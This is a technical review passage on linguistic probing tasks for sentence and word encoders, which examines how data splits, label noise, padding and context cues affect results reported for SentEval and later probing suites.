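The sentence-length and word-content tasks come from Adi and colleagues, who published them in 2017 along with a test of word order. The word-content and word-order tasks gave the probe word vectors as well as the sentence vector. For word content, the probe had to judge whether a given word occurred in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues changed the task so that the probe picks which of 1,000 words the sentence contains, with the sentence vector as its only input.

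They made the change to keep the evaluation focused on sentence vectors, but it also removes a possible shortcut. A probe that also receives a word vector could ignore the sentence and learn which words are usually present, much as the word-pair classifiers often relied on one word of the pair. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to make each word a correct answer equally often.

The two studies also differ in their encoders' training data. Adi and colleagues trained all their encoders on the same data they used for probing. Conneau and colleagues trained one of their encoders on 30 million sentences from the Toronto Book Corpus, but left out the sentences in the probing sets.

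### Which guards later suites kept

Researchers have since extended this kind of probing to other languages and to many more properties. *RuSentEval* (Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues, 2021) has 14 sentence tasks for Russian, built from Wikipedia and news text. *LINSPECTOR* (Şahin, Vania and colleagues, 2019) covers 24 languages, with tasks on single words rather than sentences. The largest multilingual set, in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023), has 247 tasks on the grammatical features of a word in a sentence. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) combines 208 English data sets, including eight of the ten tasks from the 2018 suite.

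The table lists what each of them describes. None of the rules concerns lemmas.

| Suite | Size | What the split holds out | Other guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | 10 tasks, English | Target forms in three tasks; replacement words in one | Depth, clause length and word pairs matched |
| Ravishankar and colleagues | 9 tasks, 5 languages | No rule on words described | Depth sampled by length; word pairs matched |
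| Şahin and colleagues | 15 tasks, 24 languages | Forms, because the items are dictionary forms | Ambiguous forms removed from most tasks |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | 14 tasks, Russian | Whole sentences only | Depth sampled by length |
| Acs and colleagues | 247 tasks, 42 languages | Target forms | No class more than three times as large as another |
| Waldis and colleagues | 208 data sets, English | Whatever the source's own split holds out; otherwise no rule on words | Control tasks and description length |

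Ravishankar and colleagues refer readers to the 2018 paper for details, so they may have kept the rule on target forms without mentioning it. They got similar results from the same six encoders on the original English data and on their own English data from Wikipedia, with small differences for word content and tree depth. If they dropped the rule, it made little visible difference to those encoders' tense scores. That would be mildly reassuring, though the two data sets also contain different kinds of text.

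The Russian results are harder to interpret because a probe could have done very well by memorising verbs. With a linear probe, the best encoders reached 99.8% on the tense of the main predicate in Russian, while no encoder exceeded 89.1% on the English tense task. Mikhailov and colleagues kept sentences from recurring across their sets but don't describe a similar rule for verbs. They also discarded sentences whose target word could be more than one part of speech, which makes a label easier to recall from the word alone.

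The gap could also arise because Russian usually marks the past tense with its own ending, or because only 85% of the labels in the English task were correct when checked by hand. Repeated targets should also have inflated the score for object number, but the best Russian result on that task was 83.7%, below the 86.2% for English. Mikhailov and colleagues report that simple baselines did well on most of these tasks in both languages, which they attribute to pieces of words that carry lexical or grammatical information. Testing the same probes on unseen verb forms would show how much of the 99.8% comes from recall.

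A guard designed for English may also fail in another language. Russian word order is freer, so swapping two adjacent words often leaves an acceptable sentence. Mikhailov and colleagues found acceptable sentences labelled "incorrect order" in the data of Ravishankar and colleagues and in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020), so they reversed only certain patterns, such as a preposition and its noun. A fixed list of patterns could create a new artefact, since a probe might learn to look for nouns followed by stranded prepositions. But their baselines, which included counts of short character and token sequences, stayed close to chance on this task, so any such artefact is not obvious.

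### Holding out forms when the lemma carries the answer

Şahin and colleagues took their words from a dictionary-based collection of inflected forms, and the probe receives each word without a sentence. The same form doesn't appear in both the training and test sets, as it would with running text, but different forms of the same lemma can. The Turkish collection has about 275,000 forms from 3,500 inflection tables, one for each lemma. If the researchers had drawn their 7,000 training words evenly at random, there would have been two per lemma on average, and about 86% of test words would have shared a lemma with a training word (1 − e⁻²). For Finnish, with 57,000 tables, the figure would be about 12%. The real overlap is probably higher, because they filled 80% of each task with frequent words.

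This overlap doesn't help a probe with tense or case, because forms of the same word have different labels. It can help with part of speech, one of their tasks in all 24 languages, because the forms of a noun are nearly all nouns. A probe that recognises which Turkish noun a new form belongs to can recall the right label from the forms it saw in training.

In 30% of the items in the suite's tense task, the correct answer is "none" because the word is not a verb. A probe can get these right by telling nouns from verbs, so part of its accuracy has nothing to do with tense. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) still uses the suite and includes layer-by-layer results on its tense, voice and gender tasks, among others.

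Şahin and colleagues also made a version with words in sentences, drawn from annotated corpora. They note that many training and test items become duplicates when the context is removed, and they recommend this version for contextual rather than static vectors. Probes can often identify words from contextual vectors too, so this version needs a disjoint split more than the dictionary version does.

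Acs and colleagues used the split closest to that of the 2018 tense task. Each example is a sentence with one target word, and no target word occurs in more than one of the three sets. They kept ambiguous forms such as "read", which the probe can label correctly only by using the context. With 2,000 training examples per task, there is also less to memorise.

Their weak point is noun gender, which they test in 32 languages. German "Hauses" and "Häuser" are different forms of the word for "house" and can fall on different sides of the split, but both are neuter. A probe that recognises the noun can therefore recall its gender. Splitting by lemma would prevent this, but it might also make the task much harder, because the gender of many nouns is hard to predict from anything except the noun itself.

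Even where holding out word forms prevents recall, a model can score high without pretraining. Using only the probing data, Acs and colleagues trained a small network that reads sentences letter by letter. It averaged 85.0% over all the tasks, compared with 90.4% for a probe on multilingual BERT. Many languages mark these features with regular endings, which a network can learn from 2,000 examples and apply to new words. The 5.4-point gap is therefore a better indication of what BERT's training contributes than the 90.4% score.

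### Guards inside a larger benchmark

Waldis and colleagues keep a data set's original split if it has one and otherwise divide the examples 70/10/20 into training, validation and test sets. The tense task should therefore keep its disjoint verbs. Their benchmark takes subject and object number from the five-word sentences of Klafka and Ettinger instead of the 2018 suite, so the suite's rule on target nouns doesn't automatically apply, and these tasks may not protect against memorising in the way the 2018 tasks of the same name do.

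Waldis and colleagues also checked their probes with control tasks and found an average selectivity of 0.31. This check is less useful for whole sentences. If every sentence gets its own random label, a probe cannot predict the labels of new sentences, however many words it has memorised, so selectivity becomes little more than the margin over chance. The published ranges fit this explanation. On the easier two-way tasks, scores of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 went with selectivities of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the random-label score was about 0.4.

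A reduced version, FlashHolmes, needs only about 3% of the computation because it leaves out examples that hardly affect the ranking of models. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes it as a tool for evaluating both small and large language models, and credits some of its syntax tasks to the 2018 suite. Removing examples can't put a training verb into the test set, so the split stays disjoint. But the correlation between tree depth and sentence length may return, because the matching that removed it holds for the sample as a whole, and the subset was chosen for another purpose.

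## What the suite leaves unguarded: evidence from its own baselines

Conneau and colleagues ran four simple classifiers on their tasks without an encoder, and the scores show which cues remain despite the suite's safeguards. One classifier uses only the number of words in the sentence. Two are naive Bayes classifiers, which predict a label from how often the sentence's words occur with each label in the training data. One uses single words, and the other also uses pairs of adjacent words. The fourth uses the average of the sentence's fastText word vectors, which contains information about the words but not their order.

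None of the four baselines can identify the main verb, so if they beat chance on the tense task, they must be using some other cue.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The "best encoder" column leaves out untrained encoders and those trained on a parser's output. The ceiling is the accuracy of human judges for word swap and the last two tasks. For the other tasks, it is the share of labels found to be correct when checked by hand.

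| Task | Commonest answer | Length | Words | Words and pairs | Averaged vectors | Best encoder | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 66.6 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 87.3 | 100 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 37.1 | 52.3 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 68.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
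| Word swap | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 98.0 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 82.1 | 91.4 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| Odd word out | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 54.2 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| Clause inversion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

Some of the safeguards worked well. The clause inversion task balances clause length, and the simple classifiers stay within six points of chance on it. The tense task does not control for length, and a classifier using length alone scores 56.5%. The largest remaining cue is in the three tasks whose target words do not overlap between training and test data, where classifiers using single words score 77.7%, 68.9% and 64.0%.

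### Other words give the answer away

The naive Bayes classifier most strongly associates words such as "sensed", "lied" and "announced" with the past, and words such as "uses", "chuckles" and "frowns" with the present. The split still allows a training target such as "announced" to appear elsewhere in a test sentence. In "She nodded when he announced the winner", the target "nodded" may be new to the classifier, but the label memorised for "announced" still gives the right answer.

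This works because sentences are redundant. The main verb has the majority tense in 95.2% of test sentences, and the target noun has the majority number in 75.9% of sentences in the subject task and 78.7% in the object task. Word vectors encode tense and number, so their average tends to reflect whichever value is more common in the sentence.

A rule that always answered with the majority value would therefore score 95.2% on tense, 75.9% on subject number and 78.7% on object number. The averaged vectors do worse than this rule on tense but beat it by 6.2 points on subject number and 1.1 on object number, so they must carry other cues too. English verbs often agree with their subjects ("is" or "are"), and "a" and "an" go with singular nouns. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) found that articles were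 among the words that contributed most to a probe for object number on BERT. Ties may also play a part, because a classifier can still guess right when a sentence has one singular and one plural noun and therefore no majority value.

### What conflicting sentences would reveal

Call a sentence conflicting if the target's value is not the majority value. If r is the share of sentences that are not conflicting, a probe's overall accuracy is

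accuracy = r × (accuracy on agreeing sentences) + (1 − r) × (accuracy on conflicting sentences)

With r = 0.952, conflicting sentences hardly affect the score on the tense task. A probe that is right on 93% of agreeing sentences and 10% of conflicting ones scores 89.0%, the same as a probe that is right on 90% and 70%. The first relies almost entirely on the majority, while the second usually finds the main verb. On a test set made up only of conflicting sentences, they would score 10% and 70%.

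The highest tense score in the 2018 results is 91.5%, from an encoder trained on parser output. The majority rule would score higher, so none of the tense results rule out a probe that fails on all of the conflicting sentences, which make up about 480 of the 10,000 in the test set.

The number tasks are more informative. Even a probe that got every agreeing sentence right would need to get some conflicting ones right to score above r. The smallest share it could get right is

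(accuracy − r) / (1 − r)

For subject number, the best encoder in the table scored 91.4%, so its probe must have been right on at least 64% of the conflicting sentences. For object number, the figure is at least 52%. For the averaged vectors, the same calculation gives minimums of only 26% and 5%. Guessing on ties could account for part of these minimums, but they suggest that the trained encoders keep some information about which noun is the subject or object.

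Bacon and Regier (2018), in *Probing sentence embeddings for structure-dependent tense*, objected that high tense scores on such a redundant test set are not strong evidence of sensitivity to sentence structure. They collected 12,000 to 31,000 sentences each in English, Spanish, French and Italian, and made sure that no main-verb form appeared in both the training and test sets. They also counted how many words in each sentence conflicted in tense with the main verb. They trained probes on summed word vectors, which ignore word order. In all four languages, the error rate tended to rise with the number of conflicting words, which confirms that probes without word-order information rely on the other verbs. Their abstract describes work in progress and gives no results for recurrent encoders, so it doesn't show whether those encoders have the same weakness.

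### Is redundancy a confound?

Conneau and colleagues knew about the redundancy and reported the majority figures themselves. They argue that it is not a confound, because the training and test sets share no target words and language is naturally redundant.

They are right if the claim is that one can recover the tense of ordinary sentences from a vector. Readers also use every verb in a sentence to judge its tense, and a system that classifies real text can rely on the same redundancy. Removing it would make the test sentences less like the text the encoder will process.

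But they also write that solving these tasks correctly requires an encoder to extract structural information about the main clause. Redundancy confounds that claim, because a probe on the averaged vectors can score 89.1% on tense with no information about structure. That score is therefore a better baseline than 50%.

By this measure, the tense task gives little information about most encoders. The three recurrent encoders that were trained to translate and use the network's last state as the sentence vector scored 88.1 to 88.6%, slightly below the averaged vectors. On subject number, the same three beat the averaged vectors by 4.7 to 7.6 points.

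Later studies found similar results. In *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (Perone, Silveira and Paula, 2018), averages of three kinds of word vector scored 85.5 to 87.4% on tense. InferSent, a recurrent encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 86.7%. *MLPs Compass* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) probed every layer of BERT. The best layers scored 89.2% on tense, 86.7% on subject number and 79.7% on object number, so BERT clearly beat the 2018 averaged vectors only on subject number.

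This comparison probably understates BERT's performance, because Zhou and colleagues used only the vector of the first token. Mohebbi and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors over the sentence and report more than 82% on both tense and object number at every layer.

The size of the vector also matters. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) multiplied word vectors of 300 numbers by a random matrix to get vectors of 4,096 numbers, then pooled them without regard to word order. This raised accuracy on tense from 83.7% to 86.3% and on subject number from 78.0% to 81.5%. The random matrix gives the probe more features but adds no knowledge of language. Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing an encoder with a random baseline of the same size.

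### Why word counts score below chance on the odd word out

On the odd-word-out task, the single-word baseline scores 38.0% and the word-pair baseline 39.9%. Conneau and colleagues take the low word-pair score as confirmation that word pairs don't reveal the intruder.

However, a score of 38% means that the words do predict the label, but in the opposite direction from the one the single-word classifier learned. With 10,000 test sentences and two equally common answers, guessing would nearly always score within about a point of 50%. Reversing every answer of the classifier would give 62%.

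The paper doesn't explain this, but a likely cause is the rule against reusing a replacement word across the three sets. Suppose that "river" is a replacement only in training and "lantern" only in the test. The invented counts below assume that each sentence has four nouns and verbs in total and that the experimenters replace one at random. A given original word then survives in only three quarters of the altered sentences that originally contained it.

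| Word | Training: intact | Training: altered | Test: intact | Test: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 40 | 30 as original, 60 as intruder | 4 | 3 as original |
| lantern | 40 | 30 as original | 4 | 3 as original, 6 as intruder |

In training, 69% of the sentences with "river" are altered, so the classifier learns to associate "river" with altered sentences. It also learns to associate "lantern" weakly with intact sentences, because 57% of the training sentences with "lantern" are intact. Both associations are wrong more often than right in the test set, where "river" is never an intruder and only 43% of its sentences are altered, compared with 69% of the sentences with "lantern".

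One could check this explanation by testing the classifier on held-out sentences that use the same replacement words as the training set. If the explanation is right, the classifier should score well above 50%.

If the explanation is correct, the rule made memorising harmful rather than just useless. A probe could lose points by recognising words even if it also detected some real oddities, so a score near 50% would not prove that the vector lacks information about odd words. Probes on sentence vectors may be less affected than naive Bayes, because the researchers tuned them on a validation set with its own replacement words, which favours settings that limit memorising.

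A different design avoids word cues by using the same words in both classes. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, reordered parts of intact sentences, for instance swapping a verb with its object. They put both versions of each sentence in the same split, so every word occurs equally often with each label. Averaged word vectors scored exactly at chance on all three of their reordering tasks.

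That design can't test for a wrong word directly, and it didn't remove every cue. When Wu and Ettinger deleted function words such as "the" and "of", most encoders lost some accuracy but kept much of it, so the rough position of the content words was enough to detect some of the alterations. Wu and Ettinger warn against treating success on such tasks, including those in the 2018 suite, as proof that an encoder represents syntax.

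### The untrained encoder that scored 73.3%

The strangest result in the suite also comes from the odd-word-out task, where a recurrent network with random weights scored 73.3%, while averaging the same kind of word vectors gave only 54.2%. The network used max pooling, which builds the sentence vector by taking the highest value of each feature over all the words.

Encoders with the same design scored almost the same whether they were trained to translate, copy, parse or predict the next sentence (73.2% to 73.6%). Only the one trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another differed, at 62.1%. When the network used its last state instead of max pooling, every version scored between 49.6% and 55.6%.

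Conneau and colleagues could not explain the result. They note that a random network can give the probe some information about word positions, but this shouldn't help because the intruder's position is random. They suggest that the architecture has some other useful bias and leave the question to later work.

They also compared the network with people on sentences that both had judged. People called 62% of the sentences acceptable, when only 48% were intact. The network called 83% altered when only 52% were, so it was right on at most 69% of this sample. It also flagged "I didn't come here to reunite you", where "reunite" had replaced "undermine". That counts as a correct answer, even though nothing is wrong with the sentence.

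Wieting and Kiela later ran an untrained recurrent network with max pooling on the same ten tasks. The table compares its percentage accuracy with the 2018 results. All the untrained networks used pretrained word vectors as input.

| Task | 2018: untrained, last state | 2018: untrained, max pooling | 2018: trained on English–German, max pooling | 2019: untrained, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
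| Sentence length | 36.7 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 72.8 |
| Word content | 43.8 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 94.1 |
| Tree depth | 28.5 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Top constituents | 76.3 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 76.2 |
| Word swap | 49.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 55.2 |
| Tense | 84.9 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 86.6 |
| Subject number | 84.7 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 84.0 |
| Object number | 74.7 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 79.5 |
| Odd word out | 51.1 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 49.7 |
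| Clause inversion | 64.3 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

Wieting and Kiela's network scored 49.7% on the odd word out, so the 73.3% did not replicate. It also scored 15 points below the original on word swap, while its tense and number scores were within three points of the originals. Their setup used a larger sentence vector, different word vectors and a linear probe. The probe is unlikely to explain the gap, because a linear probe had scored 73.0% in 2018. The word vectors probably don't explain it either, since both kinds give similar results when averaged.

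Other encoders did not come close to 73% either. In tests by Perone and colleagues, InferSent scored 55.8% and the best of eleven methods scored 59.2%. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, BERT reached 64.0% at its last layer. A random network from 2018 seems unlikely to have really detected odd words better than BERT.

The discrepancy may come from a problem that Wieting and Kiela found on other tasks in the SentEval toolkit. Software processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones, usually with zeros. If max pooling includes the padding, any feature that is negative at every real word becomes zero. A sentence's vector then depends partly on which other sentences were in its batch.

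Zeroed features in a sentence's vector can reveal its label. SentEval sorts sentences by length before forming batches, and the sentences with zeroed features came mostly from one class. In a data set of film reviews, 23% of the sentences had such vectors, and 91% of those were in the same class. For product reviews, the figures were 59% and 82%. Changing the order of the sentences or the batch size lowered the scores noticeably. For example, an untrained network's score for distinguishing subjective from objective sentences fell from 93.0% to 92.0%.

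Wieting and Kiela didn't test this on the odd-word-out task, and the 2018 paper doesn't describe its padding, so the link is an inference, though it fits several of the facts. A padding cue would not depend on what the encoder had learned, which would explain why training hardly changed the score. It would affect max pooling but not the last state, and it could also account for the high word-swap score. But the drops of one to two points on the other tasks are far smaller than the 23 points at issue, so the labels in this task would have to be much easier to predict from the batches. Rerunning the 2018 encoder on shuffled sentences, or pooling only over real words, would settle the question.

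If padding is the cause, it undermines the conclusion that these encoders detect semantic acceptability without having seen anomalous sentences. It would also cast doubt on the correlation Conneau and colleagues report between odd-word-out scores and results on many practical tasks in SentEval, such as classifying reviews. If the software's padding raised both kinds of score for the encoders with max pooling, it would account for some of that correlation.

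### Endings that held-out words share

A verb in the training set can share an ending with a verb in the test set, as "happiness" and "sadness" do in the letter-counting study. A probe could learn to associate the piece "ed" with the past tense and apply that association to verbs that weren't in its training data.

Conneau and colleagues classify the tense and number tasks as semantic partly because they had in mind models that treat each word as a single unit. Such a model has no access to the "-ed" ending, so it must learn from context that "walked" describes a past event. This argument doesn't apply to BERT, which breaks less common words into pieces.

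Mohebbi and colleagues measured how much each piece contributes to a probe's answer on BERT. Their sentence vector is the average of the token vectors, so they could compute

contribution of token i = (gradient of the correct label's probability) · (vector of token i)

The gradient gives the direction in which to move the average vector to make the correct label more probable. A token contributes a lot if its vector points that way. On the tense task, the endings "ed" and "s" were among the most influential of the frequent tokens at every layer reported. On the object number task, "s" and the articles were among the most influential.

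An ending is a better cue than a memorised verb because it marks tense, but it is unreliable by itself. The "s" marks a present-tense verb in "reads" and a plural noun in "books", yet BERT starts with the same vector for both. Mohebbi and colleagues found that the two uses had separated into distinct clusters after the first few layers. The irregular plurals "men" and "children" lay near the plural cluster, although they lack the ending. BERT therefore uses context to distinguish an ending's meanings, and a probe that uses the resulting vectors isn't merely matching letters.

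These results don't show whether the probe uses the ending of the main verb or of another verb in the sentence. To check that the results didn't mostly reflect what the probe itself had learned, Mohebbi and colleagues retrained it on 10% of the data. On the tense task, the new contributions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the old ones. This makes it less likely that the probe memorised a long list of words, but it could still learn a simple cue such as "ed means past" from very few examples.

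Word endings matter less for averaged word vectors. FastText can build a word's vector from short sequences of letters, whereas GloVe gives each whole word its own vector. Perone and colleagues found that fastText beat GloVe by only 1.9 points on tense, 0.9 on subject number and 2.1 on object number. Most of the tense and number information in these averages must therefore be available without using endings. One way to test an encoder's reliance on endings is to compare results on regular verbs with results on irregular ones such as "went". Another is to keep the test words' endings, as well as the words themselves, out of the training data.

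### Labels with a parser's mistakes

The parser labelled five of the tasks, and an encoder trained to reproduce the parser's output can copy its mistakes, as the 95.1% score on subject number showed.

The same encoder also scored 95.1% on object number, where the hand check found 86.5% of labels correct. If 13.5% of the labels are wrong and the probe's predictions differ from only 4.9% of all labels, the predictions must match the wrong label on at least 8.6% of the sentences, which is 64% of the parser's mistakes. The same calculation gives 59% for subject number.

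Encoders trained on parser output also exceeded the ceiling on tense (up to 91.5%, against 85%) and top constituents (up to 89.6%, against 84%), but not on tree depth. Conneau and colleagues call the high scores on the parser-labelled tasks probably an artefact, pointing out that the parser-trained encoder had no clear advantage on the odd word out or clause inversion, whose labels don't come from the parser. But it did beat the translation encoders on word swap (82.1%, against at most 73.7%), whose labels don't come from the parser either. Some of what the encoder learned about grammar must therefore be real.

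A score above the ceiling isn't always a sign of copied mistakes. On tense, the averaged word vectors, which were made without a parser, scored 89.1%, above the ceiling of 85%. The hand check covered only 200 sentences per task, so the true share of correct labels could plausibly be between about 80% and 90%. The probe may also have learned some of the parser's labeling patterns, because it trained on 100,000 of the parser's labels. But sampling error can't easily explain the parser-trained encoder's scores on the number tasks.

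Mohebbi and colleagues left subject number out of their discussion because they found significant labelling problems that could have affected their conclusions. Splitting the words more strictly between training and test data would not have helped, since the same parser labelled both. Checking the test labels by hand would prevent a probe from getting credit for reproducing the parser's errors, even with the training labels unchanged.

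## Tests that look past the target word: neighbouring words, nonsense words and harder examples

A word's contextual vector contains information about the surrounding words as well as the word itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how exact this information is and argued that a probe might solve many grammatical tasks with it alone.

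### Naming the neighbours from one vector

They trained probes to predict a nearby word from the vector of one word, a task that Zhang and Bowman had introduced for recurrent networks. They trained seven probes for each set of vectors, one for the word itself and one for each of the three positions on either side. Each probe had a hidden layer of 64 units, was trained on about 43,000 examples and predicted one of 8,282 word types. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

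| Word to name | ELMo, static vectors | ELMo, first contextual layer | BERT, best layer for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 85.0 | 81.5 | 84.8 |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

Static vectors contain no context, so the 11 to 12% for adjacent words comes from words with predictable neighbours, such as "according", which is usually followed by "to". Kunz and Kuhlmann treat the score for the word itself as an upper bound, and BERT's 62.3% for the next word is nearly three quarters of that bound. This still understates how much useful context the vector holds, because predicting "walks" when the neighbour is "walk" counts as an error, even though the wrong form would be almost as useful for many tasks.

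### The context-only hypothesis

These results led Kunz and Kuhlmann to the context-only hypothesis, according to which a probe learns its task using only the identity of the neighbouring words. A probe for part of speech could learn that "walk" is a noun after "the" and a verb after "to". The vector would only need to record which words stood next to each other, without representing nouns and verbs.

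They want the hypothesis to work like a null hypothesis in statistics, so that anyone who claims to have found grammar in an encoder must first reject it. In their view, none of the four usual baselines can do this:

- Random vectors for each word contain no neighbours, so a probe that reads neighbours from the real vectors will beat this baseline too.
- Neighbours are useless in a control task, so a low control score leaves open whether the probe uses them in the real task.
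- Static word vectors also lack context, so beating them shows only that context helps.
- Untrained encoders do mix neighbouring words into each vector, which makes them the strongest of the four. But a trained encoder may simply store the neighbours in a form that is easier to read.

The hypothesis offers another explanation for a well-known pattern. Probes tend to find parts of speech in an encoder's lower layers and relations between words in its middle layers, which some researchers have compared to the steps of a traditional language-processing system. In BERT, layers 2 and 3 are the easiest to read adjacent words from, and layers 5 and 6 are the easiest for words two or three positions away. The pattern could therefore arise because identifying parts of speech needs only the adjacent words, while identifying relations between words needs a wider window.

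Restricting the probe did not show whether the vectors encoded grammar directly. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to label the grammatical relation between two words, using either BERT's static layer or its sixth layer. If the sixth layer encoded the relations directly, its advantage should have been greatest when the probe had few training examples. But the static layer did better with up to 1,024 examples, probably because a probe can quickly learn simple cues, such as the word "the", from vectors in which words are easy to recognise. In a similar test on ELMo, they joined each static vector to a copy of itself. This doubled its length without adding information, yet the longer vectors then beat the first contextual layer until the training set was fairly large.

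The context-only hypothesis may be too hard to reject as a null hypothesis, because a strong enough probe could always get its answers from the words. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that probes can currently show only how easy a task is to learn from a set of vectors, and Pimentel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

A word's vector can also carry grammatical information about neighbouring words, not only their identities. In *Spying on your neighbors*, probes predicted with almost perfect accuracy whether the subject of a five-word sentence was singular or plural from the GPT vector of any later word. Klafka and Ettinger made sure that static vectors of those other words scored at chance, so the information must have come from context. They also report that encoders keep such features more robustly than the identity of the noun. A vector may therefore record that the subject is plural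 without recording which noun it was.

### A held-out target can still appear in training

Even when the training and test sets share no target verbs, a test verb can still appear elsewhere in the training sentences. In a tense task, for example, "muttered" might be a main verb only in the test set, but a probe on sentence vectors could still learn to associate it with the label "past" from training sentences such as "She left while he muttered". This is easiest when the sentence vector is an average of static word vectors, because a word then contributes in the same way whatever its role.

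The danger is less clear for probes on single words. Rosa and colleagues had worried that the vector of a training word might carry traces of a neighbouring test word, and the 62.3% shows that such traces can be strong. But they would help the probe only if it responded to the trace of "hauts" in the vector of "arbres" as it does to the vector of "hauts" itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained a separate probe for each position, so their results don't show whether the two are similar.

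The traces also vary with the kind of word. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to predict nearby tokens from the vectors of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for instance, the probes soon failed to identify "Star". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole expression. However, the vector may still contain the tokens in a form that a linear probe trained on general text cannot read.

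### Sentences made of invented words

One way to stop a probe from relying on familiar words, whether as targets or as context, is to test it on invented words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, did this with sentences modelled on Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took one-syllable English pseudowords that a previous researcher had checked for plausibility and added regular endings by rule, producing 1,361 forms. They then randomly replaced words in the test sentences of an annotated English corpus with pseudowords of the same grammatical form. "The teacher opens the boxes" might become "The dreeb plones the skibes". The grammatical structure stays the same, so the original annotation still applies. Their list of replaceable verb forms doesn't include the past tense, so some real content words remain.

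They tested two probes that reconstruct a sentence's dependency tree, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "She opened the letter", "opened" is linked to "She" and "letter", and "letter" to "the", so "She" and "the" are three steps apart. Both probes learn a matrix B that turns two word vectors into a predicted distance:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The structural probe learns to match the number of steps between every pair of words in the syntax tree, and its score is the correlation between predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe learns distances that make the correct tree the one with the shortest total length, and its score is the percentage of that tree's links it recovers. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained both on normal sentences, with vectors from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

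On the nonsense sentences, the perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 percentage points. It still beat all the baselines, and on BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than a probe on static word vectors with position information.

The structural probe did worse. One of its baselines ignores the words and returns the most common tree for a sentence of the given length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next. The percentage drops are large partly because the leads were small to begin with. The baseline scores the same on both sets of sentences, so BERT's own correlation fell by only 0.041.

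Since the trees were identical, the drops in score show that the probes' normal scores depended partly on the words. The probes may have memorised words, but they could also have used meaning, for example that a letter is something people open. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusions about how well the encoders capture syntax. They write that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, and they had too few pseudowords for that.

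### Is nonsense too unfamiliar?

Pseudowords such as "plones" are new to the encoder as well as to the probe, and the encoder may split them into pieces that rarely occurred together in its training data. Its vectors for them could therefore be worse for reasons unrelated to what the probe learned.

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues avoided this by building nonsense sentences from real words. They replaced each content word with another that occurs elsewhere in the corpus with the same part of speech, the same relation to the word it depends on and the same kinds of dependents. Language-specific rules corrected details such as "a" and "an". Annotators judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method that matched words less closely. Nearly all the new sentences were still harder for language models to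 predict than the originals.

The table shows the percentage of words for which a probe found both the right link and the right label, on two multilingual models. BERT uses the context on both sides of a word, while mGPT uses only the context before it.

| Language | Multilingual BERT: original | Loss on nonsense | mGPT: original | Loss on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 | 53.4 | 13.5 |
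| English | 67.9 | 4.1 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 6.7 |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 8.1 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

Most of these losses are far smaller than the 15.4 points for pseudowords. The probes, encoders and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that unfamiliar word forms caused much of the pseudoword drop. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning.

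Their test is weaker than the pseudoword test at detecting memorisation. A noun that often serves as an object can replace only a noun with the same role, so a probe that had memorised "this word is usually an object" would still be right. When Arps and colleagues matched replacements on part of speech alone, probe scores were lower. This would be expected if the probe relied on the usual roles of individual words, although these sentences were probably also less grammatical. Small drops in score on nonsense sentences made of real words are therefore good evidence that the probe doesn't need the words to make sense together, but they don't show that it would work on words it wasn't trained on.

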